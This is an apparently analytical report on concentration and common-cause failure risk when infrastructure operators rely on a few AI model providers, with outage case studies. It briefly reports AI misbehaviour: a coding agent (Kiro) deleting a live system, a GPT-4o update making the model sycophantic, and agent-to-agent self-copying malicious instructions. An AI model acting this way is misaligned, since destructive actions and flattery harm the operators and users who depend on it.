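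Competition works against concentration. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers rose by 2.2 percentage points in one month, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. However, a change of leader does not necessarily mean more suppliers. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, when Anthropic and Google together had 52%. This shift increased customers' bargaining power and the effective number of suppliers, but most users still relied on one of three companies.

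### Open-weight models and the House chairs' report

A bigger change could come from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An operator can adapt such a model and run it on its own machines (self-hosting). Grid companies have a particular reason to consider self-hosting because security standards restrict their use of clouds.

In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They write in the foreword that businesses from start-ups to the largest corporations increasingly adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding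 year, according to the summary of the report's findings in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The download figure is hard to compare with the market shares above. One download may serve a million requests a day or none, and a company can use a downloaded model for years without paying its developer. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, but told investigators that it had paid no Chinese developer. Surveys of spending would not count this use, so they may overstate the share of AI work that depends on the three leading American providers and miss a growing dependence on a few Chinese ones.

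The report provides good evidence that companies use these models and that outsiders struggle to trace them, but little evidence about infrastructure. Its three case studies are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, none of which runs a grid or a telephone network. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that "companies and utilities" would ignore security to cut costs. This prediction does not show that utilities already use the models.

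The chairs compare the models to cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread among American carriers until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that models are worse because a company can download one, rename it and pass it on inside other products. The comparison holds for tracing, as the Cursor case shows, but is weaker for removal. DoorDash's evidence suggests that a company can replace many models without much trouble once it knows where they are, whereas a carrier must send crews to every mast.

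The report's 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", which would show buyers which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in high-risk infrastructure functions. The ban would reduce resilience by leaving the operators it covers with fewer good alternatives to the big providers' services. In the ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The chairs also propose a national effort to build American open-weight models, which would lessen this problem if it succeeded.

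The supply of open-weight models from China may shrink. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which China would release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones for security and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. Operators could keep using copies they have already downloaded, but those copies would fall behind newer models.

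An operator that hosts a model itself does not depend on the model provider's service, and the provider cannot withdraw the operator's copy. But the benefit depends on where the copy runs. Airbnb's models run on the computers of American service providers, so Airbnb avoids relying on Alibaba's service but still relies on other companies' data centres.

Self-hosted copies of a model still share any fault in its weights. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Customising a model may not remove such a flaw.

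The twenty companies show the trade-off. Suppose provider B's six customers and provider D's two customers all switch to the same open-weight model and run it on their own premises. If each of the eight counts as its own supplier of computing, the effective numbers change as follows.

| Layer | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Service that runs the model | 3.3 | 4.5 |
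| Cloud or own data centre | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The switch makes a large simultaneous outage less likely, but it makes a shared fault in the weights more widespread. A provider that runs its own model can correct such a fault once for all its customers, and it knows who they are. After the switch, each of the eight self-hosting companies would have to learn of the problem and install a fix itself, and the model's developer might not know that any of them was using it.

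## The monoculture argument from software security

The third premise, that a fault in something shared affects many users at once, is older than AI agents. In 2003 Windows ran on well over 90% of personal computers, and several worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) had recently spread among them. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that this dominance put critical infrastructure at risk and that governments should end it. A trade group critical of Microsoft published the report, and security specialists were still arguing about it in 2010. Much of the report's reasoning applies to AI models, though some of it needs adjusting first.

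### The 2003 report

Geer and colleagues begin by observing that identical systems share flaws. They write that the Nimda and Slammer worms attacked millions of Windows computers because nearly all the machines had the same vulnerabilities.

When identical computers are connected, one attack can reach all of them. *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) argues both sides of the question, and in it Geer compares an attacked computer to a person who catches a disease and passes it on. Spare computers do little to prevent this. Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy, having more of the same, from diversification, having more than one kind. A utility with two identical control computers can survive a burnt-out power supply in one of them, but a worm that gets into one can get into the other in the same way.

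Attackers also have more reason to target a dominant program. Finding a flaw in a program with a hundred million users may take no more work than finding one in a program with a thousand, but it exposes far more victims. In Geer's words, Microsoft's near-monopoly on the desktop drew "a near-monopoly of the attacks".

The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) pointed out that a program's popularity also speeds up infection, because each attempt to spread is more likely to reach a computer running it. Suppose that an infected computer tries five others at random before someone cleans it. If 97% of computers run the vulnerable program, each infection causes nearly five more and the worm spreads explosively. If only 10% run it, each infection causes half an infection on average and the outbreak dies out. Diversity can therefore stop a worm altogether, but only because worms travel from victim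 to victim. When a model provider's service goes down, all its customers lose it directly, so dividing customers among several providers only limits how many lose their agents.

Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should have more than 50% of the installed base in any critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the specifications that competitors needed to make compatible products, because customers who could not switch would sustain the monoculture. By the measure used earlier for model providers, a 50% cap guarantees an effective number of at least two suppliers. They wrote that the cap would "moot monoculture risk". That is too strong, because half of an industry could still fail together.

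Some of the report is more about Microsoft's faults than about monoculture. It estimated that Microsoft's operating systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as rival systems, assuming that complexity grows with the square of a program's length. The monoculture argument does not depend on this estimate. Geer said that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad", according to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*.

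Geer was then chief technology officer of @Stake, a security firm that did business with Microsoft, and he lost his job the day after the report appeared. @Stake said it had not approved the report. eWeek reported that officials at both companies denied Microsoft had played a part in his departure. In a later debate, Geer still called computing monoculture a danger to national security.

### What the critics got right

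In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, still considered monocultures dangerous but thought the original analysis had treated computers as if they were identical potatoes. Two computers with the same operating system have different firewalls, settings, antivirus programs and patches. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) had made a similar point about the Blaster worm, which did little harm to organisations that had installed the available patches or used firewalls on individual machines.

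Schneier also credited the speed with which defenders develop and distribute patches. But a patch protects only those who install it, and the patch for the flaw Slammer exploited was six months old when Slammer struck. Geer and colleagues named two groups that fall behind on patches, ordinary users who lack the skill to install them and critical infrastructure operators, who need reliability too much to install them casually. Schneier's objection is therefore weakest for critical infrastructure operators.

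The cost of software diversity is a more serious problem. Schneier argued that one operating system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. Marcus Ranum, who debated Schneier on the subject, called the concept of software monoculture "ridiculous" and said that variety makes administration extremely expensive. In *Monoculture*, Aucsmith gave the example of airlines, which standardise their fleets to save money even though a design defect could ground every aircraft.

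An airline bears much of the loss from a grounded fleet itself, so it can weigh that loss against the savings. When infrastructure fails, outsiders bear much of the loss. As Freedom to Tinker noted, each person who adopts a popular product raises the risk to its other users and has no reason to take that into account. A grid company that chooses the same model as its neighbours keeps the savings, while the neighbours lose some of the help they could have expected from it in an emergency.

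Schneier's last objection is that a small amount of diversity adds little security. He argues that two operating systems are hardly better than one, and that a mixed network may be less secure because an attacker can choose the weakest system in it. Bradner (2004) calculated that with ten unrelated vendors a single flaw would expose only about 10% of an organisation's machines, but doubted that anyone could find more than three such vendors. The market for AI models is similarly limited, with an effective number of suppliers between three and five.

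The cost and weakest-system objections are both about diversity inside one organisation. Staff have to learn to run every kind of software, and each extra kind gives an intruder another way in if entering one machine lets them reach the rest. Neither problem arises if each of twenty companies standardises on one product and the companies choose different ones. An intruder who breaks into one company has not broken into the others, and each company needs only one kind of expertise. However, engineers on loan from a neighbour would be less useful, because they would know a different system.

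Another critic, the analyst Michael Gartenberg, told clients that diversity was pointless because any popular system attracts attackers. He noted that Macintosh users regularly had virus problems in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was in double digits. In a 2008 paper, the security researcher Adam O'Donnell used game theory to estimate the market share at which Macs would attract attackers again. His estimate was around 16% if antivirus software on Windows caught about 80% of attacks, according to Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*.

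A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. Suppose that Macs have no protection and a share m of the market, and that Windows defences catch 80% of attacks. An attack on Macs then succeeds against m of all computers, and an attack on Windows succeeds against 0.2 × (1 − m). The two are equal when m is about 17%. If Windows defences caught 95% of attacks, the figure would fall to about 5%. A market leader that improves its own security therefore makes smaller rivals more attractive targets.

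By this reasoning, all three leading model providers are already large enough to be worth attacking, and splitting the market evenly among them would not change that. Gartenberg is right that diversity does not make attackers go away, but it does limit how many operators one successful attack can reach, which was Geer's main concern.

The US Air Force faced the same choice in 2007, when it was about to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008) reported the conclusions of a workshop on the plan. It sorted attacks into three kinds: configuration attacks, which exploit mistakes in how a system is set up; technology attacks, which exploit errors in the software itself; and trust attacks, which exploit one system's trust in another. A single setup designed by experts is a good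 defence against configuration attacks, which the participants believed were the most common, but the uniformity makes technology attacks worse.

The workshop recommended adding artificial diversity, meaning small random changes to each copy of a program that don't affect its function. An attack that depends on the program's exact layout will then usually fail, but it may still crash the program. This trade-off is good for an office worried about theft but bad for a control room, which needs its software to keep running.

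The distinction is useful for AI agents too. Kiro, the Amazon coding agent that deleted a live system, had overly broad permissions, which is a configuration fault. A provider that shipped the same carefully restricted permissions to every customer would prevent many such accidents, but it would not fix an error in the model's weights.

### Twenty agents and a common cause

If each of the twenty operators loses its agent on 1% of days, they lose an average of 0.2 agents a day (20 × 0.01), whether or not the failures share a cause.

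If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k agents fail on the same day is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k operators out of twenty. Adding this up for ten or more gives about 2 in 10^15, so it would practically never happen. With a single shared cause, all twenty fail together three or four times a year.

Most real cases lie in between. Reliability engineers describe them with the common-cause share, or beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that strike all its counterparts at once. If that share is 10% and the remaining failures are independent, all twenty agents fail together on 0.1 × 1%, or 0.1%, of days, about once every three years.

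Most of the increase in risk comes from the first few per cent of shared causes. Raising the share from zero to 10% makes the loss of ten or more agents hundreds of billions of times more likely, while raising it from 10% to 100% makes that loss only ten times more likely again. For an operator with two providers, the one fault in ten that affects both determines how often all the agents fail together, so the operator may feel better protected than it is.

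This matters because harm in infrastructure usually stays low up to a threshold and then climbs steeply, so twenty failures on one day can do much more harm than one failure on each of twenty days. Grid companies normally keep enough spare generation to replace their largest unit if it suddenly stops. Losing that unit costs money, but customers keep their power. If several large units stop together, the company may have to cut customers off.

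The twenty companies have a threshold of this kind if they lend one another engineers. Suppose there are enough spare engineers to help any two companies that lose their agents. If failures were independent, more than two companies would need help on about 0.1% of days, and on almost all of those days only one would go without it. If the failures had a single shared cause, eighteen companies would go without help on 1% of days. On average, 0.001 companies a day would go without help in the first case and 0.18 in the second, about 170 times as many, although the average number of agents lost is the same.

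The comparison depends on the threshold. If there were only enough engineers to help one company, independent failures would exceed that capacity on 1.7% of days and a shared cause would exceed it on 1%. A shared cause would then produce fewer bad days, though each would be far worse.

### The case for a few strong providers

The best defence of concentration is that a large provider fails less often than a small one, because it can afford more engineers, spare data centres and security staff, and has more customers to lose. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) presents a game-theoretic model in which competing platforms' market shares depend on their relative vulnerability. In the model, a market leader has to keep investing more in security to hold its share. Microsoft's later history gives this some support. Securosis' *Ranum’s Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) noted that much of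 the original monoculture argument had assumed a company with a culture of insecurity, and that few people had expected Microsoft to take security seriously.

A strong provider is also easier to guard in one respect. Geer and colleagues worried more about millions of ordinary computers with unskilled owners than about unique, indispensable systems, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, because a society can concentrate its defences on a few known targets. A leading model provider's service is more like the emergency-call computers, since it is a known target with expert staff.

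Suppose all twenty operators share a supplier that fails on 0.1% of days instead of 1%. The average number of agents lost falls tenfold, to 0.02 a day, but all twenty agents still fail together about once every three years. The table compares this with the other arrangements and adds one in which two equally reliable, independent suppliers serve ten operators each.

| Arrangement | Average agents lost per day | Days with three or more lost | Days with ten or more lost | Days with all twenty lost |
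|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent suppliers, each down on 1% of days | 0.2 | 0.1% | About 2 in 10^15 | 1 in 10^40 |
| Suppliers down on 1% of days, with a 10% common-cause share | 0.2 | 0.17% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One shared supplier, down on 1% of days | 0.2 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One shared supplier, down on 0.1% of days | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two shared suppliers, each down on 0.1% of days | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0001% |

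If the alternative is a set of truly independent suppliers, the choice depends on how much harm a joint failure would do. The strong supplier prevents about 0.2 single failures a day but adds a joint failure on 0.1% of days. It is the better choice if losing all twenty agents at once does less than about 200 times as much harm as losing one. For agents that draft maintenance reports, a joint failure probably does close to 20 times as much harm, because twenty companies each lose a day's drafts. For agents that staff need to restore power after a storm, it could do thousands of times as much.

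Suppliers that only look independent are a much weaker alternative. With a common-cause share of 10%, joint failures are as frequent as with the strong supplier and single failures are far more frequent, so the strong supplier is better however harmful a joint failure would be. More generally, separate suppliers may each fail on a fraction p of days, with common-cause share β. A shared supplier then has fewer failures overall if its own failure rate is below p, and fewer joint failures if its rate is below β × p. If its rate is between the two, operators have to choose between fewer failures overall and fewer joint failures.

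The case for more providers over a few strong ones therefore depends mainly on whether the common-cause share is low among the alternatives. An operator can lower it by choosing suppliers with different clouds and gateways, but it can't easily find out what else those suppliers have in common.

The last row of the table bears on Schneier's claim that two is little better than one. With two suppliers, all twenty agents fail at once about every 2,700 years instead of about every three, but at least ten fail on twice as many days. Two suppliers are much better than one if the region can cope with losing ten agents, and slightly worse if it can't. A 50% cap on each supplier would therefore help a good deal in industries that can cope with losing half their agents, and not at all in the others.

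It is unclear whether leading model providers are more reliable than smaller ones. Trout and colleagues write that the large clouds now have a proven record of high resilience and low downtime, but that model providers do not yet have one. Large providers also attract attackers, so they may face more attacks even if they have fewer accidents.

### Better advice that leaves everyone worse off

In all these examples, sharing does harm only when something breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can also do harm when nothing breaks. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

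If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm often gets its evaluator's first choice. When two equally accurate evaluators disagree about who is best, each one's first choice is better on average than its second, under many plausible patterns of error. The second firm can therefore do better with its own evaluator, even if the algorithm is somewhat more accurate.

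The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm would then prefer its own evaluator, for the reason just given. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where that firm would do equally well with either. Both firms would do better at this point if they both used human evaluators, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm then improves very slightly more, each firm is better off choosing it whatever the other does, yet both end up with worse hires than if it had never existed.

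The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates, it is about 4% of the total value of the people hired. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and a sufficiently accurate one is always worth sharing.

Later work has been mostly reassuring. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon, the 2021 author.) They proved that firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half the best possible total, provided that each source is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If sources can violate this condition without limit, the loss can also grow without limit.

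Raghavan has also become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They point out that the case for diversity assumes independent errors, whereas people share biases and algorithms share training data. They also simulated an ensemble that averages the scores of several algorithms and gives every firm the result. With 1,000 candidates, the ensemble chose best, followed closely by separate algorithms, and a single ordinary algorithm was further behind. They are unsure whether building such an ensemble is practical.

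Much of this does not carry over to infrastructure. In hiring, the harm arises because two firms cannot hire the same person, whereas two water companies can both follow the best pumping schedule without interfering with each other. The result does carry over where operators compete for scarce resources such as emergency power, contract repair crews or spare transformers. If twenty agents rank the same repair contractor first, most of the companies will have to settle for a lower choice from the same list.

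The measure of success is different too. The guarantee from Kleinberg and colleagues concerns the total value of all hires, and a year's total can be high even if it includes one disaster. The guarantee's condition may also fail when it matters, because a model that consistently misreads a rare grid fault is wrong more often than right about that fault, even if it is accurate the rest of the time.

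An ensemble could even make matters worse for operators. If twenty companies sent their requests to one service that combined several models, they might get better advice than any single model could give, but the service itself would be a new common cause of failure.

One objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find "perhaps the most compelling" does seem to apply to operations. A single system tends to keep choosing what already looks best, so nobody discovers when an untried option is better. If every company in a region follows the same agent's maintenance plan, none can compare its results with those of a different plan, and it may take years for anyone to notice that a certain part is being replaced too late.

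### Where models differ from software

In some ways, a shared model is a purer monoculture than Windows was. Differences in patches, settings and networks let some computers escape the Storm worm. Copies of a model's weights are identical, and customers of a hosted model usually also share the service that runs it.

A provider can correct a hosted model for everyone at once, so no customer needs to be six months behind on a patch, as many were when Slammer struck. But slow updating also protected cautious users, who could wait to see whether a new version caused trouble for others. An update that reaches everyone at once removes that protection, as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 showed for conventional software. Trout and colleagues give a milder example from AI, a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the change a week later, after many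 users found the model sycophantic. When a provider retires a model, many customers must also change at about the same time.

Other differences make joint failure less likely. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools, documents and model version as well as on the weights. Two grid companies may use the same model with different procedures and alarm systems, so a case that misleads one agent may not mislead the other. This is somewhat like the artificial diversity that the Air Force workshop recommended, though nobody designed it. These differences give an uncertain amount of protection against shared errors, because rewording an instruction may leave the underlying error in place, and they give no protection against an outage of the shared model.

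Errors in a model also don't spread by themselves as worms do. They could if agents from different companies exchanged messages. Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, but Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that such attacks had not gone beyond demonstrations or caused a major loss.

Trout and colleagues think rapid development offers some protection, in addition to the backups and varied model families discussed earlier. Developers rebuild large parts of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to accumulate victims than in a product that stays unchanged for decades.

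Model variety and fast updates protect infrastructure less than they protect businesses in general. Variety helps only if operators use different model families, and a vendor that sells one alarm assistant to twenty companies will probably build it on a single model. Fast updates help customers who accept every one, but a grid company that tests each version first may stay on an old one for months, for the same good reasons that made infrastructure operators slow to install patches in 2003. Frequent rebuilding also creates more chances for a shared mistake.

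Insurers, who would have to pay for a joint failure, have so far avoided the risk. Trout and colleagues report that insurers exclude large outages at model providers and limit AI policies to tens of millions of dollars. This may show only that insurers lack the data to price the risk, since Trout and colleagues consider such limits reasonable for a new market.

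## Outages at a shared supplier

Model providers have a short history, but other shared suppliers have failed often enough to show how one fault reaches many customers at once. The security firm CrowdStrike (July 2024), Amazon's cloud business AWS (October 2025), the web-traffic company Cloudflare (November 2025) and Microsoft (November 2026) all had large outages and published their own explanations. These explanations deserve some suspicion because suppliers write them partly to reassure customers, but they also contain technical details that no outsider could have found, many of them unflattering.

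### Three failures in 2024 and 2025

CrowdStrike's software runs so deep inside Windows that an error in it can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers a small file of new rules for detecting attacks. Since February, the software had been set up to compare 21 pieces of data for one type of rule, but another part of the program supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the early rules of that type accepted any value for the 21st piece. One of the new rules checked for specific content there, so the software tried to read data that did not exist, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, the program that checked the file before release had passed it because that program was also designed for 21 pieces of data.

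CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft, including machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency-call centres. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to delete the file from them one by one. After ten days, about 99% of the affected systems were working again. The company normally released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once.

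Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike would have fallen below a market-share cap of the kind Geer and colleagues proposed in 2003 if regulators had measured its share of all computers. The harm was large because CrowdStrike's customers included many big organisations that other people depend on.

The AWS outage began late on 19 October 2025 in the company's oldest group of data centres, in Northern Virginia, which it calls us-east-1. Customers' programs find an AWS database called DynamoDB by looking up its name in the internet's address system. Several copies of an AWS program keep that address entry up to date, so that one can take over if another fails. Each copy was supposed to check that its list of addresses was newer than the current one before installing it. That night one copy fell so far behind that its check was out of date by the time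 it installed its list. It overwrote a new list with an old one, just as a second copy was deleting old lists. This left the entry empty, and programs could no longer find the database.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but by then the failure had spread inside AWS. The system that starts new virtual computers used DynamoDB to track physical servers. When the database came back, this system tried to reconnect to all the servers at once and was overloaded. Engineers had no established procedure for that. Later, automatic health checks wrongly marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of use, until engineers switched that safeguard off. Most services recovered about 14 hours after the outage began. It disrupted many organizations and services, including messaging apps, banks and the British tax authority's website.

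Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 started with a change to database permissions. Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their visitors, and about a fifth of all websites use it. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot, and every few minutes it sends its whole network a new file describing the features the model should use. After the permissions change, a database query returned duplicate entries, and the file doubled in size. The software that handles traffic had a fixed limit on the number of features and crashed when the file exceeded it, although it could have ignored the new file and kept the old one.

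For a while, only part of the database produced bad files, so the network kept failing and recovering, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was back to normal after nearly six. The file belonged to a machine-learning model, but its size caused the failure, and an oversized file of another kind could have done the same.

ChatGPT and Claude were among the services that people struggled to reach that day. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, so a customer might reasonably treat one as a backup for the other, but both relied on the same company to connect them to their users.

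### Microsoft 365, November 2026

A year later, on 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of office services, failed for almost a full day. The outage most affected Exchange Online, which handles email for businesses and public bodies around the world. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, calls it one of the biggest outages in the product's history.

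The defect came from a Windows fix that Microsoft made specially for its network gateway, the set of servers that connections to Exchange Online pass through. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) compares these servers to a front door. The fix passed load testing and, after Microsoft installed it in July, ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fix contained a flaw in how the parts of a Windows process took turns. When only one processor core at a time can use a shared resource, the other cores have to wait. Under heavy load, the waiting grew until it used up the server's processing power and memory, and the server stopped responding.

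The problem is worse on newer servers because they have more cores that can be left waiting. Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, and Office Watch adds that the test traffic differed from real traffic. Both conditions made the flaw less likely to show, and the tests passed.

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) says that ordinary copies of Windows did not contain the defect. This kept the defect off hundreds of millions of other computers, as advocates of software diversity would want, but it also meant that nobody else could run into the flaw first and report it. Software that only one organisation uses gets less testing in practice than software that everyone uses, and Microsoft was using this software to run email for much of the world.

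Three conditions then combined. Some of the gateway's capacity was out of service. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved automatically onto the gateway that Exchange Online uses. The North American working day then reached its peak. According to the final report, this combination was within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

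Microsoft has given different explanations for the missing capacity. In its preliminary report on 15 November, it put the loss at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated fault the previous day. In its final report five days later, it attributed the loss to planned maintenance. The difference matters for learning from the outage because a company can control the timing of maintenance but not of faults. The main point under either explanation is that each condition was harmless on its own.

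The first servers locked up at 16:20 UTC, late morning in New York. As designed, the gateway sent their traffic to servers that were still working. Those servers had the same defect and now had more traffic, so they locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. Barriers meant to keep a failure in one region from reaching others did not work, and the preliminary report gave no reason. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, also lists a failed containment system among the main causes.

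Microsoft could not end the outage by undoing its latest change, as companies usually do, because the faulty change was months old and the company's rollback tools could not quickly reverse it. Engineers had to write a new update that returned the Windows code to its earlier state. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began, and brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. Microsoft's automated recovery did not help either because its designers had not planned for such a broad failure.

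According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarises the final report, the impact ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved twelve hours later, after clearing the email backlog. The official duration is 23 hours and 50 minutes, but the length of disruption varied by customer. Redmond, for example, was without normal email for nearly 18 hours.

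Exchange Online had no other gateway to use. Office Watch reports that the service cannot switch away from this one "for scale reasons", meaning that it had grown too large for any alternative to carry its traffic.

Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* quotes Microsoft's statement of 13 November that this was a technical issue "not related to cyber or AI / agents". The denial is credible because the later reports fully explain the outage as conventional software failing under load, and no step in that explanation needs an AI agent. It is credible although Microsoft sells AI agents, and so had an interest in denying their involvement, and although the same statement blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade, an explanation the company replaced within days. The statement does not address whether AI tools helped write the July fix, which would be a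 different kind of involvement.

The table sets the four outages side by side. The two times run from the start of each outage.

| Outage | Trigger | Hidden defect | Safeguard that failed | Supplier began or completed the correction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | New detection rules | The software compared one more piece of data than it received | A checking program made the same wrong assumption | 78 minutes | About ten days for 99% of systems |
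| AWS, October 2025 | One copy of a program fell behind | Two copies could undo each other's work | A check was out of date by the time it mattered | Under 3 hours | About 14 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A change to database permissions | Traffic software crashed on an oversized file | A size limit stopped the software instead of the file | About 3 hours | Nearly 6 hours |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Less capacity, extra traffic and a daily peak | Processor cores blocked one another under load | Rerouting spread the failure, and regional barriers did not hold | 15 hours | About 24 hours |

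In all four outages, recovery took longer than correcting the fault. Recovery from the CrowdStrike outage took longest because the faulty file was on customers' machines. In this respect, a self-hosted AI model is closer to the CrowdStrike case, while a hosted one resembles the other three.

Every case also involved the failure of a safeguard, such as security software, spare copies of a program, a memory limit or automatic rerouting. Safeguards prevent other failures that nobody hears about, so a list of famous outages overrepresents safeguards that went wrong. Still, these cases suggest that an operator should count a supplier's safeguards as part of the shared dependency, because all customers rely on the same ones.

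The previous section's comparison assumed that a strong supplier fails on 0.1% of days. Microsoft had another large outage on 29 October 2025, when a faulty configuration change disrupted its Azure cloud and Microsoft 365 with it. The outage lasted 8 hours and 20 minutes, according to Microsoft's customer notice *MO1181369* (2025). Microsoft's explanation, reproduced in Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage*, was that a software defect had let the change bypass the safety checks that should have blocked it. Together the two outages lasted about 32 hours over 380 days, or 0.35% of the time. This overstates the rate, because the period begins and ends with an outage and neither one cut off every customer throughout. Even so, 0.1% looks optimistic for a single product from one of the world's largest suppliers.

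### Why healthy servers fail too

The Microsoft outage was a cascade inside the supplier and a common-cause failure for its customers, who all lost email because they used the same gateway.

Suppose ten servers share their traffic equally and each runs at 70% of its capacity. The total traffic is enough to fill seven servers. If four fail, the load on each of the remaining six rises to 7 ÷ 6, or about 117% of its capacity. When one of these overloaded servers fails, the load on each of the other five rises to 140%, and after the next failure it reaches 175%. Only turning traffic away can stop the failures from spreading.

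More generally, if servers run at a fraction u of their capacity and a fraction f of them fail, the load on each survivor is

u ÷ (1 − f)

The remaining servers can cope as long as this is no more than 1. At 70% load, that means the system can lose up to three servers in ten, provided the rest can run at 100%. Suppose a hidden defect makes servers lock up above 80%. Losing one server raises the load on the others to 78%, which does no harm. Losing a second raises it to 88%, and the cascade begins. The defect has cut the safety margin from three servers to one, and ordinary measurements would not reveal this while the load stays low.

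This is roughly what happened to Microsoft. Taking 14% of the servers out of use raises the load on the rest by about 16%, which they would normally handle. But Teams traffic and the daily peak then pushed them past a limit nobody knew about.

The same arithmetic explains the slow recovery. While a service is down, people keep trying to connect, and their programs retry automatically. In the example, the first server to restart would face all the traffic for seven servers, plus the backlog. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who explained the outage publicly, said that waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they returned, according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). Engineers have to hold traffic back until enough servers are running, so recovery from overload tends to be slow even when they know the cause. Recovery from the Azure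 outage of October 2025 was also gradual by design, to avoid overloading services as they came back, according to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to its staff and students.

Switching to backup models could overload model providers in the same way, since a backup works only if the second provider has spare capacity. In the earlier example of twenty companies, eight used provider A and the rest used B, C or D. Suppose these shares hold across the whole market and every provider runs at 70% of its capacity. If A fails, the market loses four-tenths of its capacity, the same share as when four of the ten servers failed. If A's customers spread themselves over the other three providers in proportion to their size, demand on each rises to 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 117% of its capacity. If all of A's customers had chosen B as their backup, demand on B would reach 163% of its capacity,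 while C and D would be unaffected.

On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had trouble, and TechCrunch speculated that people leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two. The companies did not confirm this. Providers can protect themselves from overload by limiting how much each customer may send, but then some customers who were counting on a backup will not get one. A backup is more dependable if the operator has reserved capacity on it or runs it on its own machines.

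### Disruptions at model providers

Outages at model providers can be full or partial. In a full outage, nearly every request fails. More often, a provider reports "elevated errors" on its status page, which means some requests fail while others succeed.

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services were down or badly disrupted for more than four hours. The company had installed new monitoring software, which sent so many requests to the system controlling its servers that the system stopped working. Engineers found the cause quickly but struggled to remove the software, because the tools for doing so relied on the system that had failed. On 10 June 2025, a routine update disconnected many of the company's AI chips from its network. That disruption lasted more than half a day but was partial, with about a third of requests to ChatGPT failing at the worst point.

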